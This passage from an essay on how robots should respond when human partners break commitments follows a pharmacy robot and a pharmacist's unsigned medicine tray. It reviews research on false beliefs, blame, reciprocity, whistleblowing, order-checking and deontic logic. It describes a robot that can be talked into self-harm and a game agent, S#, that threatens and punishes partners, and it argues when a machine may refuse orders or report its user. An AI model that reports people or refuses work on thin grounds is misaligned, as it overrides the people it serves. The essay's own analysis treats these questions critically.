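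A related experiment gives better evidence that such models can predict forgetting. People memorised a story and retold it to a robot, which used a model of memory to predict whether they had lost their place after an interruption. When it predicted that they had, it repeated the last thing they had said. Of the 22 participants, 11 worked with this robot and 11 with one that did not help. The robot helped everyone who seemed to need it and raised few false alarms. When Mira returns from an emergency, a similar model could estimate whether she has forgotten where she stopped, although checking medicines may strain memory differently from telling a story.

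### Looking for the flaw in a person's plan

A false belief matters most when someone's plan depends on it. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022), in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, call a plan valid if carrying it out from the current situation would achieve the goal. They write VAL(plan, goal) for the conditions that must hold at the start for the plan to be valid.

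In their example, Bob wants a medical kit and plans to walk from the hall to room A and pick it up. The plan is valid only if Bob is in the hall and the kit is in room A. Alice, who may be a robot or a virtual assistant, believes that the kit is in room B and that Bob thinks it is in room A. With B for "believes", her position is

B_Alice ¬VAL(plan, goal) and B_Alice B_Bob VAL(plan, goal)

Alice believes that the plan will fail and that Bob expects it to work. The method detects this mismatch and searches for actions that would remove it. Alice could tell Bob that the kit is not in room A, or move the kit there.

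A designer has to rule out some ways of resolving a disagreement between a program and its user. Suppose a planning program has a good plan that its user wrongly thinks will fail. The program could end the disagreement by sabotaging the plan so that it really would fail. Shvo and colleagues prevent this by adding conditions on what counts as a solution.

In the tray 12 example, Mira might plan to leave the tray at the loading point for the robot and go to lunch. The plan works only if the label is signed. If the robot believes that the signature box is empty and that Mira thinks she signed it, it has found a misconception. If it believes that she also knows the box is empty, her plan contains no such misconception, and the robot has to look for another cause.

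In an online study, 40 people played members of an emergency response team who had partly false information, such as the wrong location for a supply tent. None made a workable plan at first, but all 40 did after the assistant gave them the facts the method had selected. The share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5% to 95%. Since the researchers had planted the false beliefs, the study shows that the method selects useful facts, but not that it can discover what a real person believes.

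The method slows down sharply as it tracks more agents and more layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs. In a search-and-rescue test, it took about two seconds with two or three of each, but about 26 minutes with five of each. A pharmacy will rarely need more than three layers.

*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind (Technical Appendix)* describes a version for Pepper, the humanoid robot that Dissing and Bolander also used. Alice puts a bowl in a kitchen cabinet and leaves. Bob then moves it to another cabinet and leaves too. When Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup, the robot infers that she is making soup and will look for the bowl in the wrong cabinet, so it tells her where the bowl is. The robot also estimates which way people are facing, so it could take into account that Mira had her back turned when the technician replaced the label.

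Its weak point is recognising events. The robot detects seven kinds, such as picking something up or leaving the room, using rules written for each scenario. In one scenario, it assumes that anyone close enough to a phone charger is picking it up. A pharmacy robot with a similar rule might see Mira standing next to a tray, conclude that she signed it, and then diagnose a false belief that she does not have.

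### Where the starting probabilities come from

The robot needs a prior for each cause, whatever method it uses to predict behaviour. Mao and Gratch list the sources people use: what they observe, what others say, past dealings, stereotypes and cultural norms. A robot can use most of these, but stereotypes would make it quicker to suspect some staff than others before they had done anything.

The robot could estimate how likely each explanation is from the pharmacy's own records. Suppose the hospital investigated 100 unsigned trays and found that 45 resulted from a false belief, 30 from an emergency, and 25 from a deliberate decision. The robot could start with those proportions and adjust them to the morning's events, for example by raising the probability of a false belief if a technician has just replaced a label. These records probably understate deliberate skipping, because someone who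 skipped a check on purpose may say they thought they had done it.

A designer might instead ask a language model for the likely cause, but *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for caution. In two simulated environments, leading language models often gave feedback that was poorly suited to the situation or badly timed. A method based on theory of mind did better, and users preferred it. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

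### Whether people feel bound to a robot

The prior probability of deliberate disregard also depends on how seriously people take an agreement with a machine. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, distinguish a commitment from a sense of commitment, which is a feeling of being bound that can arise without a promise. In their example, two factory workers, Polly and Pam, always smoke together in their afternoon break. If Polly doesn't turn up one day, she may feel she owes Pam an explanation, although they never agreed to meet. The feeling is likely to be stronger if the habit has lasted for years, if Pam relies on Polly's lighter, or if Pam climbs five flights of stairs to get there.

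Michael and Salice suggest that people could feel bound to a robot in the same way, even if they deny that anyone can owe a robot anything. Similarly, someone may feel obliged to throw a ball for a dog that has come running to play. This is an argument from analogy, but an experiment by Székely and colleagues (2019) offers some support for it.

Powell and Michael describe the experiment in *Feeling committed to a robot*. People played a version of the computer game Snake, collecting apples with a partner. The apples appeared more and more slowly, so each round became duller as it went on. Before each round, the partner had to solve a captcha, a small puzzle that unlocked the game. People kept playing for longer when they had watched the partner solve a long, difficult captcha. The effect appeared whether they thought the partner was a person or the humanoid robot iCub.

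Seeing a robot make an effort may therefore make people more persistent. But staying a little longer in a boring game is very different from keeping a promise on a busy ward, and the players had not promised the robot anything.

A robot that works too well can make its human partner less attentive. Powell and Michael cite evidence that pilots who rely too much on an autopilot can miss things they should be monitoring, and they expect similar lapses in people who work with robots. If the pharmacy robot catches every missing signature, Mira may gradually stop looking for them. Her lapses would then result partly from how the hospital set up the job, and a robot that looked for causes only in her mind would miss this.

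Other research suggests that people have fewer scruples about taking advantage of machines than of humans. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play games in which they could cooperate or gain at the other player's expense. Participants expected AI players to be as cooperative as humans but were less willing to cooperate with them. In a 2025 study by Karpus and colleagues, people in the United States again cooperated less with AI players than with humans, while people in Japan treated the two about equally.

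Mira might therefore take a promise to the robot less seriously than one to a colleague, and this may vary by country. But the games are a poor guide to the prior for tray 12. Only the machine lost out when someone took advantage of it in a game, whereas Mira knows that a patient depends on her check.

### How far to trust a particular person

A robot can also learn from past dealings how reliable an individual is. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi and colleagues (2019) gave a humanoid robot this ability. The robot played a game in which people told it where to find a hidden object, and some misled it. It learned whose advice to follow, and used its memories of earlier partners to decide how far to trust a new one.

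Briggs proposes a similar measure of trust in an operator's ethics. The robot would lower it after finding the operator at fault and then check that person's orders more carefully. This is fair only if the robot knows why each earlier failure happened. If it lowered its trust in Mira every time a box was empty, it would penalize her for replaced labels and emergencies, and it would then be more likely to blame her for the next empty box. Only failures that she could reasonably have avoided should count. The robot should also track her reliability and her honesty separately, since a pharmacist who often forgets to sign may always tell the truth about it.

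### Working through the evidence on tray 12

Mira has accepted the job, so the robot can ignore the possibility that she doesn't know about it. For brevity, the robot in this example considers only three explanations, with priors from the hospital's records. "Deliberate" means that she knows the tray is unsigned and wants it to go anyway.

At 9:32, Mira pushes the tray towards the robot. She would be quite likely to do this if she thought she had signed the label (0.6) or had decided to skip the check (0.7), but unlikely to if a nurse had called her away and she meant to finish later (0.05). The robot updates its priors with Bayes' rule and tells her that the label has no signature. She pushes the tray forward again. If she had only been mistaken, she would be unlikely to do this after being told, so the robot sets the likelihood of the second push given a false belief at 0.05.

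| | False belief | Called away | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of the first push | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.175 |
| **Probability after the first push** | **0.59** | **0.03** | **0.38** |
| Likelihood of pushing again once told | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after the second push** | **0.09** | **Less than 0.01** | **0.91** |

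After the first push, a mistake is still the most likely explanation. The estimate changes mostly because of what Mira does after the robot tells her about the label, so the robot learns more by saying one sentence to her than by watching her for a long time.

The figure of 0.91 depends on assuming that she heard the robot and that the prior probability of a deliberate decision was 0.25. If there is an even chance that she did not hear the robot over the noise of the pharmacy, the probability that she is acting deliberately is only about 0.60. If she heard it but the prior was 0.10, with the difference split equally between the other two explanations, the probability is 0.77.

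The robot may also have left out the true explanation. Perhaps Mira checked the tray, but the signing screen keeps rejecting her badge. She would then probably push the tray forward both before and after the robot spoke. If the robot gives this explanation a prior of 0.05 and a likelihood of 0.8 for each push, and scales down the other priors so that they all sum to 1, the explanation's final probability is 0.18 and the probability of a deliberate decision falls to 0.74. The robot could check the screen's error log to see whether it rejected her badge.

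Even if the robot were certain that Mira was acting deliberately, it would not know whether she was justified. She might be skipping the check to catch up before lunch, or the ward might have phoned to say that a patient is having a severe allergic reaction and needs the adrenaline on the tray. She would push the tray forward twice in either case, so the robot could not tell which was true however many pushes it saw. It needs to hear her reason, and the ward can confirm whether it called.

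## Responding to a broken commitment

The robot can hold tray 12 until it hears Mira's reason, but holding the tray doesn't get any medicine to the ward. The robot also has to respond to the missed signature, and the table lists nine options for doing so, from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What the robot does about tray 12 | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delivers other trays and checks again in a few minutes | Mira knows the tray is unsigned and will soon be back |
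| Signal | Stays beside the tray with "No signature" on its display | She is close enough to notice |
| Remind | "Please sign tray 12 when you can" | She has forgotten |
| Correct a false belief | "A technician replaced the label on tray 12 after you signed it" | She thinks she has done her part, or that the job isn't hers |
| Ask | "Is something stopping you from signing tray 12?" | The cause is unclear, or her badge or plans may be the problem |
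| Re-plan or take over | Calls a second pharmacist | She can't sign, or has a more urgent duty |
| Object | "I can't take tray 12 without a check" | She is skipping the check on purpose |
| Report | Tells her supervisor | She carries on after the robot objects |
| Stop cooperating | No longer accepts trays from her | She does this repeatedly, and milder responses have failed |

The ranking reflects how much pressure each response puts on Mira, which is a poor guide to what the patient needs. If the ward is waiting, the robot should call a second pharmacist at once, whatever the cause, and find out about the signature afterwards. It can't do the check itself, because the hospital requires a pharmacist's judgement.

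Correcting a false belief takes little effort and may make stronger responses unnecessary, so the robot should check early whether a false belief caused the broken commitment. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat many breakdowns as mismatches between what a person assumes when giving an instruction and what the robot's sensors and connected devices show. A language model lists the assumptions behind the instruction and the evidence needed to test them, and the robot checks this evidence before it acts. If Mira pushes tray 12 forward because she assumes the label is signed, the camera can show that it isn't. The system identified the mismatches in ten everyday cases. This is evidence that a robot can find a false assumption, but it doesn't show whether people will accept the correction.

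### Reaction and repair

Fernandez Castro and colleagues divide the response to a breach into two steps. The reaction makes the person aware that they haven't done what the robot expected, and the repair gets the joint task going again. If a visitor stops following Rackham, the museum guide, the robot could react by stopping, looking back and waiting. As a repair, it could then approach the visitor and ask whether everything is all right.

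Either step can fail if the robot skips the other. A visitor who only sees the robot stop may think the tour is over, while one who only hears a friendly question may not realise that the robot expected them to follow. In the pharmacy, the robot could react by staying beside tray 12 with "No signature" on its display, then go to the bench and ask Mira about it. Rackham's pause works because the visitor is nearby, but Mira can't see the loading point from the counter, so the robot has to go to her or send a message.

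When the robot itself breaks a commitment, Fernandez Castro and colleagues suggest that it should recognise the person's reaction, such as "Wait for me!", apologise, and change its speed. A more capable robot could notice the failure before anyone complained. Before it objects to the missing signature, the pharmacy robot should check whether it delivered tray 12 late or blocked Mira's way to the bench.

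### What ought to happen after a breach

After 9:30, Mira can no longer sign on time, but what happens next still matters. A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that applies when someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as paying a fine for a late library book or apologising to a friend you have hurt. Similarly, the robot ought to call a second pharmacist if Mira has not signed by 9:30.

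These obligations cause trouble in deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Let O mean "it ought to be the case that", s mean "Mira signs by 9:30", and c mean "the robot calls a second pharmacist". Four statements all seem true:

1. O s: Mira ought to sign by 9:30.
2. O(s → ¬c): it ought to be that if she signs, the robot doesn't call anyone, because the call would waste a colleague's time.
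3. ¬s → O c: if she doesn't sign, the robot ought to call.
4. ¬s: she doesn't sign.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply O ¬c, so the robot ought not to call. The last two imply O c, so it ought to call. Nothing in this logic can be both obligatory and forbidden, so an ordinary late signature produces a contradiction.

Dropping the rule makes matters worse. In logics of this family, a single conflict implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden, so the robot would have to deliver every tray and also deliver none. Even without such a conflict, these logics can imply O(s ∧ c), which means that Mira ought to sign on time and the robot ought to call a replacement anyway.

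In 2002, Carmo and Jones published one solution, which separates ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, Mira ought to sign and nobody ought to call. Once it is settled that she won't sign, the robot actually ought to call. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" means the same thing in both statements and that the obligations differ only in when they apply.

Timing seems the easier idea to program into a robot. The robot works towards getting Mira's signature until it is settled that she won't sign, and then calls a second pharmacist. If she says at 9:10 that she can't finish, the robot should call then instead of waiting for the 9:30 deadline. Mira's duty to tell the robot that she can't finish is itself a contrary-to-duty obligation.

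Carmo and Jones also want a logic that can represent that a violation has occurred. If the second pharmacist signs at 9:45, the tray can go, but the log should still show that nobody signed by 9:30. Otherwise the hospital might never learn that its schedule gives Mira too little time.

### Choosing a response when the cause is uncertain

The robot often has to respond before it knows whether a breach was innocent or deliberate. It can do so by comparing what each response would cost in either case. The following costs are invented:

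| Response | Cost if innocent | Cost if deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | 1 | 12 |
| Ask | 2 | 6 |
| Report | 20 | 3 |

A reminder barely disturbs someone who forgot, but it gives someone who is deliberately skipping checks more time to continue. A question takes a little longer to answer, and a person acting deliberately may lie. Reporting the person quickly stops a deliberate breach, but if she is innocent, it can damage her reputation and make her less willing to work with the robot.

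If p is the probability that the breach was deliberate, the expected costs are:

- **Remind:** 1 + 11p
- **Ask:** 2 + 4p
- **Report:** 20 − 17p

Reminding has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1/7 (about 0.14), asking when p is between 1/7 and 6/7 (about 0.86), and reporting when p is above 6/7.

When Mira first pushed the tray forward, the robot estimated p at 0.38. The expected loss was 5.18 for reminding her, 3.52 for asking and 13.54 for reporting, so the robot should ask. Its question can include the missing fact, as in "Tray 12 has no signature. Did you mean to send it?" When she pushed the tray again, p rose to 0.91. The expected loss was then 5.64 for asking and 4.53 for reporting, so reporting is the better choice by this measure.

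This result is fragile. If a false accusation costs R instead of 20, reporting becomes cheaper than asking only when p is above

(R − 2) / (R + 1)

The limit rises to about 0.93 when R is 40 and about 0.97 when R is 100. At a p of 0.91, asking is the better choice whenever the penalty for a false accusation is more than about 32. The estimate of p is also uncertain. Under other assumptions, the robot reached values from 0.60 to 0.77, and asking is the best choice throughout that range.

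In the table, every deliberate breach also counts as wrong, although Mira may be trying to get adrenaline to a patient with a severe allergic reaction. Suppose reporting a justified breach carries a loss of 20, the same as reporting an innocent one. When p is 0.91, asking then has a lower expected loss than reporting if more than about 7% of deliberate breaches have a good reason. A hospital can't know that percentage precisely, so the robot should ask for her reason before it reports her, unless the delay would put someone in danger.

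### How people react to a robot that blames them

People may resent a robot's complaint even when it is fair. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?*, Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010) had people teach a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the person, itself or the team. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them, and preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two.

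*Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction* (Kaniarasu and Steinfeld, 2014) also compared robots that blamed the user, themselves or the team, and found that blame affected trust. Later papers describe this result differently. *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation* (Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp) says that all three kinds of blame lowered trust, with no significant difference between them. *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021) cites the 2014 study as evidence that people trust a robot less when it blames them.

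Van der Hoorn and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the robot is right about who did worse. Sixty students each played a counting game with the humanoid robot Pepper, and every pair learned it had come sixth. The screen showed a lower score for either the student or Pepper. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job", which matched the scores for half of the students and contradicted them for the rest.

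Students Pepper blamed found it less trustworthy and less friendly, and were less willing to work with it again. Whether the blame was correct made no significant difference to these ratings. Almost all of these students were indignant, but they didn't rate Pepper's competence significantly lower, so they may still have believed its answers while disliking its manner.

In the same experiment, Pepper seemed slightly friendlier when it wrongly blamed itself, although the difference was not quite significant. Buchholz and colleagues had an on-screen character lose a puzzle game with a human partner, apologise, and say that it had caught a virus. They concluded that combining blame with an attempt to repair trust can let a partnership continue without loss of trust. But if the pharmacy robot falsely said that it had lost Mira's signature, the hospital would investigate the wrong problem. The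 robot can instead say what is missing and what has to happen next, without blaming anyone.

These experiments provide little evidence about broken commitments. In Pepper's game, a student who deserved the blame had only scored lower than the robot, not broken a promise. The complaint also came too late to help the team. Most research on repairing trust studies what a robot should do after its own failures, such as apologising or explaining. Much less is known about how it should respond when a person fails to do their part.

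There is better evidence that people will accept correction from a robot with a recognised role. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues (2024) dressed a robot as a security guard and had it manage a queue at a children's event for ten days. It led newcomers to the end of the queue and admonished people who behaved inappropriately. Visitors generally complied, and both they and the staff viewed the robot favourably.

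That is encouraging because, as Edirisinghe and colleagues note, people in earlier studies often ignored robots that admonished them, and some treated the robots as immature technology. But the visitors were strangers following a familiar rule, while Mira works with the same robot every day. The robot should probably present its objection as the hospital's rule and avoid sounding as if it has authority of its own.

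The robot should also speak to its partner in private if it can. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation* (2022) points out that calling out a violation can make a person look bad in front of others and can also seem controlling. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) supports direct, formal rebukes that match the severity of the violation, but it tested unethical requests, not broken commitments.

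### What blame is for

Blame can have a use even if nobody says it aloud. Briggs, in *Blame, What is it Good For?* (2014), treats it partly as a judgement about a person's character that helps a robot decide how to work with them in future. In the example, a delivery robot called Postie has too many parcels and gives some to Bob, who agrees to deliver them. One urgent parcel never arrives. Briggs gives five possible explanations, each with different consequences for what the robot should do next:

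| What happened to the parcel | What it means for working with Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob stole it | Avoid relying on him, and report the theft |
| He forgot it | Be more careful about giving him anything urgent |
| He couldn't get into a secure office | Don't give him deliveries to restricted areas |
| He left it with someone who has a similar name | Make sure he checks names |
| He delivered it, and someone else took it | Change nothing about how the robot treats him |

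The robot can't make these decisions from a single blame score. Bob might get the same moderate score for forgetting the parcel as for misreading the name, but only his forgetfulness is a reason to worry about every urgent job. The robot should likewise record that Mira tends to forget trays after an interruption, or that her badge fails at one screen, because a score of 0.57 includes neither fact.

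Briggs also warns that a robot can express blame by accident. In a 2007 experiment by Gupta and colleagues, people found an indirect reminder of the form "X is not done yet" ruder than a direct order, although indirect requests usually sound polite. Briggs explains that people can hear such a statement as a complaint. "Tray 12 has no signature yet" may therefore annoy Mira more than "Please sign tray 12". If a technician replaced the label, the robot could say so to make clear that it isn't blaming Mira.

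False reports can also damage a robot's own reputation. Briggs imagines Postie guarding sheep and raising so many false alarms that the townsfolk stop believing it, and nobody comes when there really is a wolf. Similarly, if a robot wrongly reports Mira several times, her supervisor could stop paying attention to its reports. The robot should therefore count the later warnings that people will ignore among the harms of a false accusation.

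However, a robot's concern for its reputation is a poor substitute for a rule. Briggs acknowledges that a robot concerned only with what the people around it think would have no reason to avoid a wrong that they all accept. For example, in a pharmacy where everyone skips checks, nobody would blame the robot for saying nothing.

### Repeated breaches

Partners who meet every day can each decide whether to cooperate based on how the other has behaved. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5.

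Tit-for-tat is a simple form of reciprocity in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It works badly when players sometimes make mistakes or misread each other's moves (noise). If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one betrays the other by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns betraying each other. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

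Generous tit-for-tat reduces this problem by forgiving some betrayals at random. If both players forgive one betrayal in four, an accidental betrayal leads to three retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. At that rate, a partner who deliberately betrays every other round averages about 2.9 points per round, slightly less than with steady cooperation. But if the player forgives half of the betrayals, that partner averages 3.25 points, more than with steady cooperation.

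In the pharmacy, a replaced label or glare on the camera is noise, so the robot should forgive some empty boxes even when it can't establish the cause. It also shouldn't retaliate as players do in the game, because patients would suffer if it withheld a delivery over Mira's missed signature. Instead, it can remind her earlier, ask her to confirm a tray when it would once have taken her word, or suggest that the hospital split the trays between two pharmacists.

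Crandall and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could cooperate with many kinds of partner. They compared 25 existing algorithms and found that S++ did best overall. S++ keeps a set of strategies and chooses among those that might meet the payoff target it has learned. Generous tit-for-tat did well in the prisoner's dilemma but was inconsistent across other games. Even S++ reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did no better at cooperating consistently with each other.

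They then built S#, which adds messages to S++. For one of its strategies, the process is roughly as follows:

1. S# proposes what both players should do and threatens to punish its partner for not doing it.
2. If the partner does its part, S# sends praise. If not, it expresses dissatisfaction.
3. If the partner gained from the breach, S# announces a punishment and keeps the partner's payoff low until the breach has left it worse off than cooperation would have.
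4. S# says that it forgives the partner, and renews its proposal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that breaks a deal to cooperate gets 5 points instead of 3. If both players then refuse to cooperate, the partner gets 1 point a round. After one such round its total is 6, the same as if it had cooperated, so S# punishes it for one more round to make breaking the deal a net loss. The punishment is therefore proportional to the gain and limited in length.

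S# also follows a partner's proposals less often if that partner tends to break its word, and sometimes stops sending messages when its own proposals repeatedly fail. In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#. Many people broke some of their verbal commitments. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept their word and maintained cooperation once it was established, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# programs.

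The study shows that clear messages help both before and after a breach, but it can't show that the threats were necessary, because it only compared having messages with having none. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and it sent messages expressing pleasure while punishing its partner. A hospital should leave out the threats, hatred and pleasure in punishment, but it could keep the clear statement of what each side will do, the explicit forgiveness, and the new offer. For example, the robot might say, "Yesterday's tray is sorted out. Can you sign today's by 9:30?"

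The study's results may not apply to a ward, for two reasons. The players always knew what their partner had done, so S# never had to deal with a signature that had disappeared. The computer interface also hid who the partner was, and many people couldn't tell that S# was a machine. Mira knows she is dealing with a machine, and she may care less about keeping its goodwill.

### Reporting a person

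If talking to Mira doesn't work, the robot may have to tell somebody else. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider when a machine should disclose wrongdoing that it would normally have to keep confidential. They use "whistleblowing" only for reports about the organisation that makes or runs the machine, partly to prevent "random snitching". They treat a report about a user as a possible exception to confidentiality, like those that let a doctor disclose something about a patient.

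On this account, reporting Mira would breach her confidentiality, so it would need a justification. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart home that detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room and calls the police. They say it isn't clear what such a machine should do, and favour very strong privacy at home. The case for reporting is stronger in the pharmacy, where Mira is at work and patients depend on the check. But the hospital should tell staff in advance what the robot records and who it may report to.

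Slavkovik and colleagues have only sketched their system for handling machines' reports about organisations. It would accept a disclosure as whistleblowing only if the machine had privileged access to the information, made a serious allegation, and used an authorised channel. The allegation would also have to make sense and not contradict reliable evidence. The machine would normally start with the organisation's own compliance staff, but could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter was urgent or the first step failed. These tests would also help to screen reports about individuals.

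For tray 12, the robot should first tell Mira that it intends to report the problem, then contact the supervisor the hospital has chosen to handle such reports. If that supervisor has ordered everyone to skip the checks, the problem is organisational wrongdoing, and the robot needs a way to report it to someone else.

The robot's report to the supervisor should contain what happened and what Mira said about it. For example, the robot could report, "Tray 12 had no signature at 9:30. I told Mira at 9:32, and she pushed it forward again. She says the screen rejected her badge." The supervisor can check this account. The robot should leave out an estimate such as "91% likely to be deliberate", because the supervisor can't check it and it could harm Mira even if it later turned out to be wrong.

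The robot's strongest response would be to refuse to work with Mira at all, which would affect every patient whose medicine she checks. The robot can refuse an unsigned tray on its own, but the hospital should hear Mira's side and then decide whether to take her off the job.

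## Checking an order before carrying it out

If the robot obeyed Mira's order to record tray 12 as signed, it would itself be breaking a norm. A nurse could read the false entry moments later, so the robot has to check the order before acting on it.

### Five checks

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, programmed a Nao, the small humanoid robot from the false-belief experiment with three-year-olds, to check orders in this way. They list five conditions that an order to do X should meet before a robot accepts it:

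1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X now, and is it normally able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate a norm?

If the robot doesn't know how to do X, it should ideally also work out whether it could learn, from whom, and whether learning would take longer than the person is willing to wait. The capacity check has two parts because a robot with a broken arm may be able to carry trays next week, while a robot without arms will never be able to. The priority and timing checks cover a robot that could do the job but is busy with another job.

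In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues show what can happen without the last two checks. One robot follows a stranger who asks it to come along, though the stranger has no authority over it. Another is supposed to stay in the common area of a care home but leaves because a resident wants help in her room, a request outside its current duties. A third rips a board off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more plank, though the contractor never gave it permission to take other people's property.

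In the Nao's software, the last two checks work together through a rule:

obl(robot, X) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬X) ⇒ goal(robot, X)

Here obl(robot, X) means that the robot has an obligation to do X, and per(robot, ¬X) means that it may leave X undone. The robot therefore adopts X as a goal if its role obliges it to do X and nothing permits it not to. It is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. In the demonstration, the robot had permission to leave an order undone only when the action might harm someone, including the robot itself.

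### "I will catch you"

The Nao stood on a table and obeyed orders to sit down and stand up. When the person told it to walk forward, it accepted the goal at first, because it had a procedure for walking, the person had authority over it, and it had no information suggesting that walking was unsafe. But the procedure starts by switching on the robot's sonar sensors, which detected no surface ahead. The goal failed, and the robot said that it could not walk forward because there was no support.

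The person repeated the order. The robot had stored what the sonar found, so this time it could infer that walking might damage it. The order failed the permissibility check before the robot tried to move, and the robot refused, saying, "But, it is unsafe." It had treated the same hazard as a practical failure the first time.

Then the person said, "I will catch you." The robot's rule about edges allows for exceptions:

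*no support ahead* ∧ ¬*exception* ⇒ *walking forward might harm the robot*

The promise provides the exception, so the robot can no longer infer that walking might harm it. Without that inference, it has no permission to ignore the order and is still obligated to the person to carry it out. The robot said "Okay", and when it was next given the order, it walked off the table and the person caught it.

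The robot would have walked off the table even if the person had been lying about catching it. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* (2017), Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into badly damaging itself. The software didn't check whether the person was within reach, had free hands or had kept earlier promises. A more careful robot could check all three, but a person who passed these checks might still step back at the last moment.

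### Mira's order

The checks give these results for the order to record tray 12 as signed:

| Check | What the robot finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has a procedure for writing to the log | Pass |
| Capacity | The log is online | Pass |
| Priority and timing | It has no more urgent job | Pass |
| Social role | Mira may give it orders about trays, but perhaps not about signature records | Depends on the hospital |
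| Permissibility | The entry would be false, and a patient could get the wrong dose | Fail |

If only a records manager may order changes to signatures, the robot could stop at the social role check and tell Mira that she lacks the authority. That would be true but unhelpful, because she might ask the records manager to repeat the order, and the entry would still be false. The robot should run the permissibility check even if an earlier check has failed, so that it can give the more important reason for refusing.

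The Nao would refuse this order under its principle about harm only if a designer had also told it that nurses rely on the log when they give medicine. A safer design would add a separate principle that the robot must not record anything it believes to be false. The robot could then refuse without predicting who might read the entry.

Mira may say, "I'll sign it in a minute." The robot doesn't have to judge whether she is honest, because it can wait until she signs and then make a true entry. The Nao couldn't wait, since it had to step off the table before the person could keep the promise. If Mira says she has already checked the tray, she may be right, but the log records signatures and the label is still unsigned.

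### When to question an order

Running every check on every order can slow a robot down. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, consider when a robot should question an order, as well as what could justify a refusal. They use ten examples to distinguish three grounds:

- Objective grounds, where evidence shows that the robot can't or shouldn't comply. For instance, its battery is empty, or a patient asks it for water while another is showing signs of cardiac arrest.
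- Normative grounds, where complying would break a legal, ethical or social norm. For instance, someone asks it to send phishing emails, or a passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street.
- Practical grounds, where complying would be inefficient. For instance, someone asks a cleaning robot to mop up a spill that another robot is due to clean later.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the robot check whether an order is feasible, then safe, then normatively acceptable, then efficient. Briggs and Scheutz treat safety as part of permissibility, but a separate safety check is useful because safety refusals and normative refusals may need different rules about who can overrule them. Slavkovik and colleagues also say that Briggs and Scheutz don't consider a robot's own schedule. This criticism seems unfair, since one of Briggs and Scheutz's five checks is about priority and timing. Mira's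 order would fail the safety check because it endangers a patient who hasn't agreed to take that risk.

Three proposed designs would let a robot decide when to question an order. In the simplest, the robot has a fixed list of orders it always refuses, defined by the task, the situation or the person giving the order. In the second, the robot runs the sequence of checks only when an order crosses a threshold, for example by interrupting another job or raising a possible conflict with a norm. In the third, the robot starts by checking a random sample of orders and learns which tasks, situations and users tend to need checking.

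Slavkovik and colleagues warn that a fixed list is not very robust, because a designer can't foresee every bad order. But the pharmacy can foresee this one, and Mira can't persuade the robot to ignore an entry on a list. Thresholds are a sensible way to handle the rest. The learned design is the least suitable, because harmful orders are rare and a random sample may not contain any. It could also learn to distrust a particular pharmacist instead of judging her order. Nobody had built any of the three proposed designs when the paper appeared.

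### When duties clash

Sometimes a robot will violate a norm whether it obeys or refuses. In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle imagine a robot that cares for a largely immobile person at home. The person wakes in severe pain and asks for pain medicine. The robot must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine, but the connection is down. The robot also has a duty to keep the person's pain as low as possible, and it knows the medicine would do no harm.

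With O for "ought" as before, let p mean "the robot has permission", h mean "the person is in pain", and g mean "the robot gives the medicine". In this example ◇ means "it is physically possible that". The clash is as follows:

1. ¬p → O¬g: without permission, the robot ought not to give the medicine.
2. h → Og: if the person is in pain, it ought to give the medicine.
3. ¬p: it has no permission.
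4. h: the person is in pain.
5. O¬g: from 1 and 3, it ought not to give the medicine.
6. Og: from 2 and 4, it ought to give the medicine.
7. ¬◇(g ∧ ¬g): it can't do both.

Here the duties conflict even though nobody has done anything wrong, unlike in the case of Mira's late signature, where the contradiction arose after somebody had failed to meet an obligation.

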